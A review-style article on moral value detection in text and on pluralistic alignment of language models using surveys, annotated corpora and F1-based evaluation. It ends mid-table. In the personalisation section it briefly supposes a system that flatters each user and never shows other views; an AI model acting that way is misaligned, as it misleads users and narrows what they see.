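# Extracting moral values from text and using public-opinion data to represent values in language models

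## Values, value surveys and the aim of pluralism

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer many questions on which people disagree. Researchers have tried to bring human values into these systems in two ways. Some build programs that identify the moral values expressed in a text. Others use surveys, public consultations or individuals' judgements to make a model represent a particular group's values.

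Much of this work aims at pluralistic alignment. Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions and values, and pluralistic alignment recognises that those values differ from person to person. Common training methods take little account of these differences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the highly rated ones. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this fits the model to an average preference and treats variation between people as noise.

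### What a value is

Suppose a friend shows you a poem she is proud of, and you think it is bad. Should you lie to spare her feelings? Someone who says a small lie is fine is stating an opinion about one kind of act. Someone who reads two chatbot replies to the question and picks the more tactful one is showing a preference. If everyone in your family praises whatever a relative has made, and frowns on anyone who does not, the family has a norm. Values, such as honesty or concern for the friend's welfare, underlie all three.

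Most of the later work uses the definition by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in *Basic Human Values* calls values "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance" that guide people's lives. The key word is "trans-situational", which separates values from opinions and norms about particular acts, objects or situations. An honest person, for example, cares about honesty at the tax office as well as when responding to the poem. People also rank their values, and Schwartz (2022) adds that they rarely become aware of them until an action would help one value they cherish and hurt another, as in the example of the poem.

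Values are harder to collect than opinions because the two do not match one to one. Two people may both approve of lying to a friend about a poem, one out of care for the friend and the other to avoid a quarrel. Two others may both value honesty and kindness but disagree about the lie because they weigh the two differently. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) argue that values are still a better target for alignment than preferences, because preferences shift with context, while values last and explain people's choices. That is plausible, but the same stability makes values less useful for predicting what someone would do in a particular case. If you know only that a person values honesty and kindness, you cannot yet say what she would tell her friend.

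Computer scientists have often used these words loosely. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) reviews 92 papers on morality in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Sixty-one of the papers do not define their terms, and some use "morality", "value" and "moral foundation" as synonyms. A program's score for detecting "morality" therefore means little unless the reader knows which list of values its builders had in mind.

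### Two lists of values from psychology

Most builders take their list of values from psychology. Vida and colleagues found that 49 of the 92 papers were based on Moral Foundations Theory and six used Schwartz's theory.

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other social psychologists developed Moral Foundations Theory to explain why people everywhere make moral judgements but condemn different things. They proposed that humans share several innate moral foundations and that each culture builds on them differently. The usual five are care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and purity/degradation. In the case of the poem, care counts in favour of the lie. Honesty is not one of the five, so anyone who labels texts with this list must put the objection to lying under fairness or loyalty, or leave it out.

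The main dispute is whether the foundations are separate. Kurt Gray and other psychologists argue that people condemn an act because they perceive it as harming someone, even when the act is disloyal or impure. If they are right, "care" and "purity" label different topics of moral talk, not different mental mechanisms. The labels could still be useful for sorting texts, but a program's ability to tell them apart would not be evidence for moral foundations theory.

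The theory belongs to moral psychology, which describes how people make moral judgments. Vida and colleagues correct a paper that had called it an ethical framework. Whether loyalty *ought* to count against honesty is a question for moral philosophy, and labelled text cannot settle it.

Schwartz's list is wider, since it takes in goals such as pleasure and success that few would call moral. He derives ten basic values from three needs that every society must meet: those of individuals as biological organisms, those of coordinated social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. Around a circle, they run:

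- self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge) and hedonism (pleasure);
- achievement (success by social standards) and power (status and control);
- security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of acts that upset others or break expectations) and tradition (acceptance of inherited customs), the last two sharing a wedge;
- benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), which leads back to self-direction.

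Neighbouring values on the circle express similar motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. Two axes summarise the pattern, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. If an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlation with the others should therefore fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Schwartz illustrates the use of the theory with answers from more than 35,000 people in the European Social Survey of 2002–3, who said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated negatively with conformity and tradition and positively with hedonism and universalism.

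The poem shows a limit of the list. Benevolence is clearly relevant to the dilemma, but Schwartz's original questionnaire includes "honest" among the items that measure benevolence, along with "helpful" and "loyal". Both sides of the dilemma therefore fall under benevolence, and you could not tell from that label on a text about the poem which side the writer took.

The main question within Schwartz's theory is how many values there are. Schwartz has always held that his circle of values is a continuum, like the colours, and he wrote in 1992 that his division of it was arbitrary, but researchers went on treating the ten values as separate. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same circle into 19 values and tested the result on 6,059 people in ten countries. Statistical analyses distinguished the 19 and largely confirmed their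 order. The finer division can matter for values that the old list combined, such as the two kinds of concern it put under security. An earlier study of Italy, Spain and Germany, cited in the paper, found that concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did not predict it at all.

When a program assigns value labels, ordinary scoring counts each wrong label as one error. It ignores the continuum, on which confusing tradition with stimulation is a much larger error than confusing it with conformity.

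### The World Values Survey

Psychological theories name values, but finding out how common those values are in a population requires a survey. The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, runs in waves that each last several years. In every participating country, a local team draws a sample, usually of at least 1,200 people, meant to represent the adult residents. Interviewers, mostly working face to face, ask everyone in the sample the same questions, translated as needed.

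Most questions offer fixed answers. Interviewers ask whether people believe in hell, whether freedom or security matters more, and how far abortion can be justified on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A question about the poem in the same format would ask how far lying to spare a friend's feelings can be justified, from 1 to 10. The result for a country is a distribution of answers, and the average may hide disagreement. A mean of 5 could come from a population whose answers cluster around 5 or from one split between high and low answers.

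The survey mostly records opinions, and analysts infer values from how the answers correlate. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel did this with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers. They found two and used them as the axes of a cultural map on which each country is a point. The traditional versus secular-rational axis combines answers on the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and whether children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination. People in countries near the traditional end tend to rate religion, obedience, nation and authority highly and reject abortion. The other axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values.

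A place on this map is a very compressed summary. Neither axis measures honesty between friends, so a language model could match the position of Japan or Brazil exactly and still misjudge what people there think about the poem. A model's answers to the survey's questions may also depend on how they are worded. In 2022, Johnson asked Google's LaMDA model about the importance of family in nearly equivalent wordings and got divergent answers (*Measuring the Machine*, 2026). Current models are much stronger than LaMDA, but the test is still worth running before treating one answer to one wording as a model's "value".

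### How a system stores values, and how to score it

A value representation is the form in which a system holds values. Five forms recur, and the poem shows how much they differ.

| Form | What it might hold about the poem |
|---|---|
| Label | "care", attached to a text that defends the lie |
| Written statement | "Friends owe each other the truth, gently told" |
| Vector | a list of numbers that places the text near other texts about tact |
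| Distribution of answers | 60% approve of the lie, 30% disapprove, 10% say it depends |
| Model weights | a model whose answers have changed after training, with no separate record of any value |

How values are represented determines what people can check. Anyone can read and dispute a value written as a statement, but not one that exists only in a model's weights. Vectors and other statistical summaries fall in between. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a component may predict people's choices well without corresponding to any stable value or social group.

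An embedding is a vector that a model computes from a text. Training places texts with similar meanings close together, but texts that express opposite values can end up close together too. For example, "Lying to a friend is kind" and "lying to a friend is unkind" share a subject and nearly all their words, so an ordinary embedding model may place them side by side. Kim and colleagues therefore train theirs to bring two texts together when both support the same value or both oppose it. They also looked at how strongly a text supports or opposes a value, which a label alone doesn't record. When several language models scored the same texts from −10 to 10 on a given value, the scores differed in sign for 48% of the items. Ranking texts against each other reduced this to 29%, which is still high.

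Developers first train a language model on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. In fine-tuning, they continue the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that its answers become more like those in the dataset. The dataset may consist of texts with value labels, US poll results from the American Trends Panel and the General Social Survey, or examples made from the Integrated Values Survey, which joins the World Values Survey to its European counterpart.

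Programs that assign labels usually get an F1 score. Suppose human annotators have judged that 20 of 100 texts express care. A program flags 25 texts, and 15 of them are among the annotators' 20. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, 15/25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the true cases that it found, 15/20 = 0.75. F1 combines them in a way that punishes a low value of either:

F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

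Accuracy would be a poor measure here. The program classified 85 of the 100 texts correctly, but a program that never flagged any text would get 80 right without finding care at all. F1 measures agreement with the annotators, because their judgements define the correct answers. If the annotators all come from one country or political camp, a high score means that the program identifies values as that group does.

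### Three kinds of pluralism

A model that represented everyone's values well would still need some way of using that representation when people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this.

**Overton pluralism** is named after the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Asked about the poem, the model might reply that many people see a small lie as kind when nothing depends on it, that others think friends owe each other the truth, especially if she plans to publish, and that some would look for something true to praise. Wu and Bodhwani measure such replies with two ratios analogous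 to recall and precision. Coverage is the share of people's views that appear in the reply, and validity is the share of views in the reply that people hold. If people hold four views and the reply gives five, including three of those four, coverage is 0.75 and validity is 0.60. Somebody must still decide which views are reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance by presenting a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one.

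**Steerable pluralism** means that a model can answer faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. A model told to answer as a strict follower of Kant, who held that lying is always wrong, should reject the lie about the poem, while one told to put the friend's happiness first should probably accept it. However, the model may caricature the perspective. Suppose 70% of a group approve of the lie, and a model approves in 50% of its answers by default but in 95% when told to answer as a member of that group. The instruction moves the model in the right direction but too far, leaving it 25 points from the group instead of 20. Wu and Bodhwani therefore propose comparing a model's distance from real survey answers with and without the instruction, and counting only a reduction as success.

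**Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of that population approve of the lie, 30% disapprove and 10% say it depends, a model asked a thousand times should approve in about 600 replies. This suits researchers who want to simulate a survey, but it is much less suitable for a person who wants advice about her friend, because she gets one answer, in effect picked at random. The approach also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and it is unclear which population a general chatbot should match.

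Sorensen and colleagues suspected that ordinary alignment training makes distributional pluralism worse, so they compared several models before and after it. They measured the gap between the models' answers and people's survey answers with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. For Google's Gemma model, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for people in the United States and from 0.33 to 0.51 for people in Japan. It rose in nearly all their comparisons. The models were small and are now old, but Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, again found that training models to follow instructions reduced the match with human distributions. He also describes a further training method that often improved the match on data the model had not seen, so the loss does not seem inevitable.

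Researchers disagree about whether personalisation, which means fitting a model to one user, is a form of steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as one. Wu and Bodhwani treat it separately because accurately predicting one person's choices does not show how well a model represents disagreement in a population. Their caution seems right, since a system that flatters each user could score well on personalisation without ever showing anyone a view other than their own.

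### Value pluralism, political pluralism and relativism

Philosophers used the word "pluralism" long before computer scientists did, and for different claims. Value pluralism holds that there are several basic values and that none of them reduces to another or to a single master value. A value pluralist thinks that the lie about the poem protects one real value, the friend's comfort, but sacrifices another, honesty between friends, and that this is still a loss even if lying is the better choice. This is a claim about values themselves, so whether it is true doesn't depend on whether people agree with one another.

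Political pluralism concerns how people who disagree should live together. Its defenders want institutions that leave room for competing views. Someone can want this and still believe that a single value, such as happiness, underlies all the others. Relativists, by contrast, hold that a moral judgement is true only relative to the standards of a culture or a person, so the same lie could be right for your family and wrong for mine, with nothing further to settle. Value pluralists need not accept relativism, and Isaiah Berlin, one of the best known, rejected it.

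The three kinds of pluralism in AI are closest to political pluralism, since they concern what a system should do about disagreement. They don't require relativism. A model that reports that 60% of people approve of the lie is describing those people's views, which may or may not be right. Vida and colleagues found several papers presented as descriptive that used a model trained on survey or crowd data to pass moral judgement on new cases.

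Many value pluralists hold that values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them, but most machine learning needs such a scale. To train a model on both honesty and kindness, for example, a developer typically adds them up with weights such as 0.7 and 0.3. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that incommensurability is incompatible with their own proposal for benchmarks that trade off several objectives, as well as with most machine learning.

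### Whose values, and which pluralism?

Any system that represents values therefore raises the questions of whose values it represents and which kind of pluralism it serves. Wu and Bodhwani organise the field along similar lines and give a reason for asking both questions. Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other approve of a particular lie. A model that swaps the two figures correctly predicts 50% approval across the whole population, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

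Whose values a dataset represents is often less obvious than its name suggests. They may be the values of a national sample, of a few annotators who labelled the training texts, or of another language model that wrote the texts. Among 29 papers that named both an objective and a human reference group, Wu and Bodhwani counted 18 cases of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and only four of Overton pluralism, all four of which considered a population as a whole. A program that detects values in text does not directly serve any of these aims, though it might help with Overton pluralism, for instance by checking whether a reply about the poem mentions both honesty and kindness.

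## Finding moral foundations in text

Value detection is the task of deciding which values from a fixed list a text expresses. Most programs for this task look for moral foundations. Researchers began by counting words, and later trained models on texts that people had labelled. Now they often ask a large language model, which tends to do better than a trained classifier on kinds of text that were not in the classifier's training data, and worse on kinds that were.

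### Counting moral words

The Moral Foundations Dictionary (2009) contains 324 words and word stems in 11 categories. Each of the five foundations has a list of virtue words and a list of vice words, and an eleventh list contains general moral terms. A program looks up every word of a text and reports the share of words in each category.

Suppose the dictionary lists "loyal" as a loyalty virtue and "hurt" as a harm word. In a sentence about the friend's bad poem, "A loyal friend would not hurt her with the truth," these are the only matches among ten words, so the sentence scores 10% for loyalty, 10% for harm and zero for everything else. These scores seem reasonable, since the speaker cares about loyalty and harm. But if "not" is deleted, both words still match, although the sentence now recommends hurting her. "How loyal of you to laugh at her poem" scores for loyalty although it accuses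 someone of betrayal. "She cried all night after you read it out" scores zero because it contains no moral word.

Real tweets cause the same trouble. *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (Lin, Hoover and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a call to "ban KKK", whose moral content is clear only to a reader who knows that the Ku Klux Klan is a hate group. It also compares a tweet praising a governor's honesty with one looking forward to marriage equality under the next governor. Only the first has much to do with authority, but a program that ignores word order may label both as being about authority because both contain the word "governor". The paper's program took word order into account and looked up names in Wikipedia. On 4,191 tweets about Hurricane Sandy, it performed about as well as a single human annotator.

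The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), which Frederic Hopp and colleagues published in 2021, keeps the word counting but replaces the fixed lists with probabilities. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) describes the data behind it: 854 annotators made 73,001 highlights in 1,010 news articles, each marking the passages that expressed a foundation assigned to them. A word's weight for a foundation reflects how often annotators highlighted it when they were looking for that foundation. With invented weights, the sentence about the loyal friend might come out like this:

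| Word | Care | Fairness | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| loyal | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| friend | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| hurt | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| truth | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The words "friend" and "truth" now contribute to the scores, and the sentence gets some credit for fairness, the closest of the five foundations to honesty. Deleting "not" still doesn't change any of the scores.

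### What the annotators did

To teach a program about context, researchers need texts that people have labelled. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Hurricane Sandy, the 2015 Baltimore protests and the 2016 US election. At least three of 23 trained annotators read each tweet. They could give it any of ten labels (a virtue and a vice for each foundation) or mark it as non-moral.

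*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) describes a collection of 16,123 Reddit comments from 12 forums about US politics, French politics and everyday life. Annotators attended lectures, practised on sample comments and discussed their disagreements, and the five who did best labelled the remaining comments. The labels split fairness into equality and proportionality but did not separate virtues from vices. Annotators also recorded how confident they were and whether a comment expressed its morality openly or by implication.

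Raw agreement would overstate how consistently these annotators apply the labels, because most texts lack any given label. Two people who rarely use "purity" will agree about it most of the time, regardless of what the texts say. Researchers therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 86% of texts when chance alone would give 80%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30.

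Annotators often do no better than that. *MoralBERT* (Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination, labelled by nine researchers familiar with the theory, who agreed with a kappa of 0.32. For the Twitter corpus, *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports low to moderate agreement, which was clearly lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness. One reason is that the foundations overlap. The coding guide in *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), which covers posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, warns that a sentiment may seem to concern authority but also fit loyalty, leaving the annotator unsure whether to choose one label or both.

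For training and testing, researchers usually combine these judgements by keeping every label that at least half of a text's annotators chose.

### Training a model on the labels

MoralBERT is a set of classifiers built on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. BERT is an encoder, meaning it turns text into vectors rather than continuing it. The vector for a text depends on all its words and their order, so "would hurt her" and "would not hurt her" can get different vectors.

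Preniqi and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each virtue and vice. During training, the copy for "care" processes a post and outputs a probability that the post expresses care. The training program compares this probability with the annotators' majority label and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. It goes through the dataset five times. Because moral labels are rare, the program counts errors more heavily on posts that have them, so that the classifier does not learn to predict "no" for every post. If 20 of 100 posts express care, an error on one of those 20 is multiplied by 100/20 = 5, and an error on any other post is multiplied by 100/80 = 1.25.

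They also trained an "adversarial" version meant to transfer better between platforms. A second classifier predicts from the same vector whether a post came from Twitter, Reddit or Facebook, and training changes the vector so that this prediction fails. The moral classifier then has to rely on features that the platforms share.

The test compared this version with GPT-4, which received a one-sentence description of each label and no examples. These are F1 scores from 2024:

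| Test | MoralBERT (adversarial) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labels, new posts from all three platforms | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Ten labels, Facebook posts after training on Twitter and Reddit | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Liberty, new posts from the training platforms | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Liberty, Facebook posts after training on Twitter | 0.19 | 0.39 |

MoralBERT clearly improved on a dictionary method, which scored 0.26 on the first test, when the posts came from platforms it had trained on. Its average score halved on Facebook, a platform it had not trained on. Some of that drop must be due to harder posts, because GPT-4, which had trained on neither set of labels, also fell from 0.31 to 0.25. MoralBERT's drop was much larger, and adversarial training raised its Facebook score by only 0.02 over the ordinary version.

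MoralBERT's lead on familiar platforms should also be discounted somewhat. The Reddit annotators had not distinguished virtues from vices, so Preniqi and colleagues did so with a program that scores emotional tone. MoralBERT could learn the labeling patterns of both the program and the annotators during training, while GPT-4 had only the descriptions.

### Asking a large language model

A zero-shot classifier works from instructions, without labelled examples. In *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024) compared GPT-3 as a zero-shot classifier with three classifiers built on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. They trained each RoBERTa classifier on one part of the Reddit corpus, such as US politics, and tested it on the other parts. The RoBERTa classifiers reached average F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.75, and GPT-3 reached 0.59 to 0.69.

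Those averages are much higher than MoralBERT's, but they include the non-moral label, which is common and easy to identify. It makes up about three quarters of the labels for the comments on French politics. No model scored above 0.29 for purity.

In a follow-up by Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models meet moral values*, GPT-4 scored highest of six large language models, with an average F1 of 0.55. The paper left non-moral comments out of this average, so the score does not mean GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3. GPT-4 did best with two prompts, one asking whether a comment had any moral content and another asking which foundations it expressed. When a single prompt asked both questions, its score fell to 0.50.

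GPT-4 scored 0.61 on comments about everyday life and 0.49 on those about US politics, where the annotators also agreed less. It scored 0.69 for care but only 0.30 for authority. It found 67% of the comments that annotators labelled "authority", but only 19% of its authority labels matched theirs. The researchers left out French politics because the annotators agreed too little there, which probably raised GPT-4's overall score.

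*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested prompting on a wider range of material, using 13 collections of labelled text and three psychological questionnaires. These 16 datasets cover four frameworks, which are Moral Foundations Theory, Schwartz's values, Morality-as-Cooperation (seven categories, such as family, reciprocity and property) and Common Morality (ten rules, such as "do not deceive"). Under Common Morality, the objection to lying about the poem has its own label. A MoVa user can switch frameworks by changing only the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier needs new labelled texts and new training.

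MoVa's main finding is that prompting a model about all the moral foundations at once works better than using a separate prompt for each, as earlier studies had done. On the Reddit corpus, this raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity, another name for purity. Adding definitions, examples or a request for reasoning brought no significant further gain.

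To find out why, Chen and colleagues went back to separate prompts but listed in each one which of the other four foundations the model had already found in the text. F1 rose by 0.09 to 0.29, about as much as with the single prompt. They conclude that the model uses the connections between foundations. The model may also apply the purity label too readily when asked only about purity, and seeing the alternatives may help it match doubtful cases to a more suitable foundation.

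Mformer, a set of five fine-tuned classifiers from *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, did better than MoVa on tweets, news and Reddit comments, the kinds of text Mformer had trained on. Chen and colleagues also compared the two on four other datasets by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random text with the label than to a random text without it. MoVa scored higher on all five foundations in three of these datasets. In the fourth, a collection of long arguments, Mformer was slightly ahead on loyalty (0.85 to 0.83) and sanctity (0.83 to 0.82). AUC measures only ranking, so 0.83 does not mean that 83% of the labels are right. The researchers did measure accuracy on another unfamiliar dataset, where MoVa had the highest, at 0.60.

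They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 labelled examples. The model without fine-tuning still had the best score in 12 of the 20 combinations of four datasets and five foundations. Fine-tuning seems to teach a model how particular annotators label particular kinds of text, which is useful only while the annotators and the kind of text stay the same.

GPT-4o-mini is now old, and current models may well increase the advantage of prompting. But annotators disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can score against their labels. In one dataset of moral rules of thumb, MoVa already matched the reference labels for liberty more closely than human annotators did. One of the rules was that people should be free to choose the relationships they prefer. MoVa labelled it "liberty" and the reference did not, so MoVa's label was scored as an error even though many readers would choose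 it.

### Moral phrases and moral demands

The label "care" also doesn't show how a writer is using the value. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, study moralizations, passages that use a moral value to support a demand. One of their examples is "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals." A neutral report that researchers have collected data on child poverty may contain equally moral words without making a demand.

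Their corpus consists of 11,503 German passages from seven genres, including parliamentary debates, court reports and letters to the editor. Two annotators with a background in linguistics decided whether each passage was a moralization, and their agreement was unusually high for this field (kappa = 0.71). The annotators had a checklist and only a yes-or-no question to answer. Other annotators then marked the phrases that expressed moral values, the demand, and the people or groups involved.

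Becker and colleagues gave the same tasks to five large language models, including GPT-5-mini, with seven prompts each. One task was to find the phrases that expressed moral values and assign them to foundations. F1 never exceeded 0.22 on this task, even with half credit for phrases that only partly overlapped with the annotators'. When the models had to state the demand, human raters gave the results an average of 4.27 out of 5.

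Part of the explanation is that the two tests score different things. Suppose the annotators marked "unnecessary suffering" in the sentence about meat as care/harm, and a model marks "causes unnecessary suffering to animals" as care/harm and "should" as authority. The partial overlap earns half a point, so precision is 0.5/2 = 0.25, recall is 0.5/1 = 0.50 and F1 is 0.33. The same model could summarise the demand as "people should give up meat" and get full marks, because the raters judged only whether the meaning was right.

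Inexact phrase boundaries explain little of the low score, however. The best F1 was already 0.20 under strict scoring, which gives no credit for partial overlap. Most errors must have been missed phrases, added phrases or wrong foundations. The annotators marked only the values they considered morally relevant, so a model could also lose points for a defensible addition.

The test of demands was also easier because the annotators had already identified all 73 of its passages as moralizations. The raters judged the output of each model's three best prompts on these passages, so a model could not lose points for inventing a demand in a neutral text. This is a serious omission because the models found too many moralizations. In a sample of 150 passages, they labelled 59% as moralizations on average, while the three experts averaged 38%. The rating of 4.27 shows that a model can restate a moral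 demand when there is one, but not that it can tell whether there is one. On the yes-or-no task of identifying moralizations, the best F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.78.

The models' errors resemble those of the dictionaries. The models often mistook neutral uses of words such as "duty" or "responsibility" for moralizing, including words inside quotations. They also missed demands that the writer only implied, and sometimes missed irony and negated demands.

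### Whose reading is correct?

All these scores treat the annotators' combined answer as the truth. Suppose three people label "A loyal friend would not hurt her with the truth". Anna chooses loyalty, Ben chooses loyalty and care, and Chloe thinks the remark is about tact and marks it as non-moral. The majority label is loyalty. A classifier that adds care then scores lower for agreeing with Ben, and the combined label leaves out Chloe's reading.

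What "correct" means here depends on the question. If we want to know which values the writer meant to express, there may be a right answer that some annotators missed. The Weibo guide shows how hard that answer can be to find. A statement may belong under purity if a conservative Christian wrote it and elsewhere if someone else did, and annotators often do not know who wrote it. The guide tells them to rely on explicit signals and to infer intentions only when they can strongly defend the inference. It also says that no one can objectively determine whether a moral label is accurate.

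Readers may see different values in the same text, and their own morals may affect what they see. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) examined this with texts about "canceling", the public withdrawal of support from people for something they said or did. The annotators agreed moderately on the stance of a text (alpha 0.501) but much less on acceptability (0.222). They also filled in a moral foundations questionnaire. Their scores showed no statistically significant relationship with gender, age or stakeholder type, so the researchers grouped them by their answers instead. If this holds more widely, a team that balances its annotators by age and gender could still end up with a single moral outlook.

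One response to disagreement among annotators is to predict it. A model can learn from Anna's, Ben's and Chloe's labels separately and estimate how each of them would label a new text. This gives a distribution of labels instead of the single label an ordinary classifier gives. *Learning Moral Diversity* models individual annotators in the Twitter corpus this way, while some later systems describe each person in a short written value profile.

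Most annotators label only a small part of a corpus, which makes their individual perspectives hard to capture. Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues describe a solution that Golazizian and colleagues proposed in 2024. A small group of annotators first labels enough texts to train a shared model. Each new annotator then labels only a few texts, which are used to adapt the model to that person. In tests on two datasets, one with 2,000 Reddit posts and 24 annotators, the method captured individual perspectives better than earlier methods while using a quarter of the usual labelling.

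Modelling disagreement is risky if some of it is error. When Becker and colleagues rechecked passages in their test set that annotators had called neutral, they ended up with 278 more moralizations. A model trained on the original labels would have treated those oversights as a point of view. But *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* warns that forcing annotators to agree can suppress real variation in how people read moral language. Asking annotators for their reasons would help distinguish error from real disagreement. An annotator who missed the irony in "how loyal of you" will probably withdraw the label when someone points it out, but one who thinks tact is not a moral matter may not change their mind.

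Even a perfect model of the disagreement in the Twitter corpus would represent only the 23 people who labelled it. That is a small group for pluralistic alignment, and an unusual one because all of them had learned to interpret tweets using the same five foundations.

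## Detecting Schwartz values in arguments and news

Schwartz's refined list of 19 values fits the example of the friend's poem better than the five moral foundations do. A writer who defends the lie may express "benevolence: caring" or "conformity: interpersonal" (avoiding upsetting other people), while one who argues for telling the truth may express "benevolence: dependability" (being someone others can trust). Such specific labels could show which side a writer took, but programs assign them much less accurately than they assign broad ones.

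### The ValueEval tasks

In a shared task, organisers publish labelled texts and teams compete to predict the labels of a test set. Two shared tasks called ValueEval, held in 2023 and 2024, used lists of values based on Schwartz's theory.

The 2023 task used about 9,300 arguments, each with a conclusion, a stance for or against it, and a premise. Someone might oppose the conclusion "the state should plan new towns" with the premise "people should decide for themselves where to live", which expresses self-direction. Crowdworkers labelled the arguments using the organisers' scheme, which grouped 54 specific values into 20 categories. The winning team combined several fine-tuned language models and reached an average F1 of 0.56 across the categories.

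The 2024 task moved to single sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Its corpus contains 74,231 sentences from 2,648 documents in nine languages, along with machine translations into English. Annotators highlighted the shortest passage in a sentence that expressed a value, chose one or more of the 19 refined values, and marked whether the text presented each value as attained or constrained. Their guidelines label "We need to do more to protect the environment" as "universalism: nature", attained, because the sentence calls for action on behalf of nature. The best entry that used only the English version scored 0.28.

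The drop from 0.56 to 0.28 came with a change in the kind of text, so it does not mean that the teams got worse. Premises give reasons, which tend to reveal values, whereas about half of the sentences in the 2024 corpus express no value.

### Rare values and the decision threshold

This kind of value detection is multi-label classification. The program makes 19 separate yes-or-no decisions about each sentence, so a sentence can get no label, one or several. Most of the correct answers are "no", and some values are rare. Of the 14,569 test sentences, 1,151 express societal security and only 31 express humility.

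Suppose a smaller test has 10,000 sentences, with 800 labeled societal security and 20 labeled humility. Two models each flag 800 sentences for security, and 480 of those flags are correct. Model A never flags humility, while Model B flags 20 sentences for it, 10 of them correctly.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for societal security | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F1 for humility | 0.00 | 0.50 |
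| Micro-F1, which pools all decisions | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each value | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Model A's failure to detect humility barely lowers its micro-F1. Macro-F1 gives every value equal weight, so most work on the 2024 corpus uses it. *Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text* (de la Cruz, Karanik and Ossowski, 2026) tests a system of language models with micro-F1 instead, so its results are not comparable with the scores below. The test also seems to have left out sentences that express no value, which probably made it easier. It used 7,600 texts, exactly the number of validation sentences that express a value.

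A classifier outputs a probability for each value, and a threshold turns the probability into a yes or a no. When only one training sentence in 400 expresses humility, a model will seldom give that value a probability as high as 0.5, the obvious threshold. If three sentences that express humility get probabilities of 0.35, 0.22 and 0.06, a threshold of 0.5 misses all of them. A threshold of 0.2 catches two but also produces more false positives. Researchers usually pick the threshold that works best on a validation set, which they keep separate from the training and test data.

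The choice of classification threshold matters a good deal. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) raised a classifier's macro-F1 from 0.281 to 0.311 just by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.30. In a follow-up, *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), setting a separate threshold for each value raised macro-F1 by as much as 0.05. For the rarest values, such a threshold is based on very few examples, since the validation set contains only 43 sentences that express humility.

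### Is there a value, and which one?

Yeste and Rosso used DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, and limited themselves to models that run on one consumer graphics card. They predicted only whether a value was present, not whether it was attained or constrained.

They began with an easier question, whether a sentence expresses any of the 19 values. Their classifier reached an F1 of 0.74, and they conclude that a model can reliably learn to detect this from single sentences. "Reliably" is generous, because a program that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.67, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.51 (the share of test sentences that express a value).

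Naming the value was much harder:

| System | Macro-F1 over 19 values |
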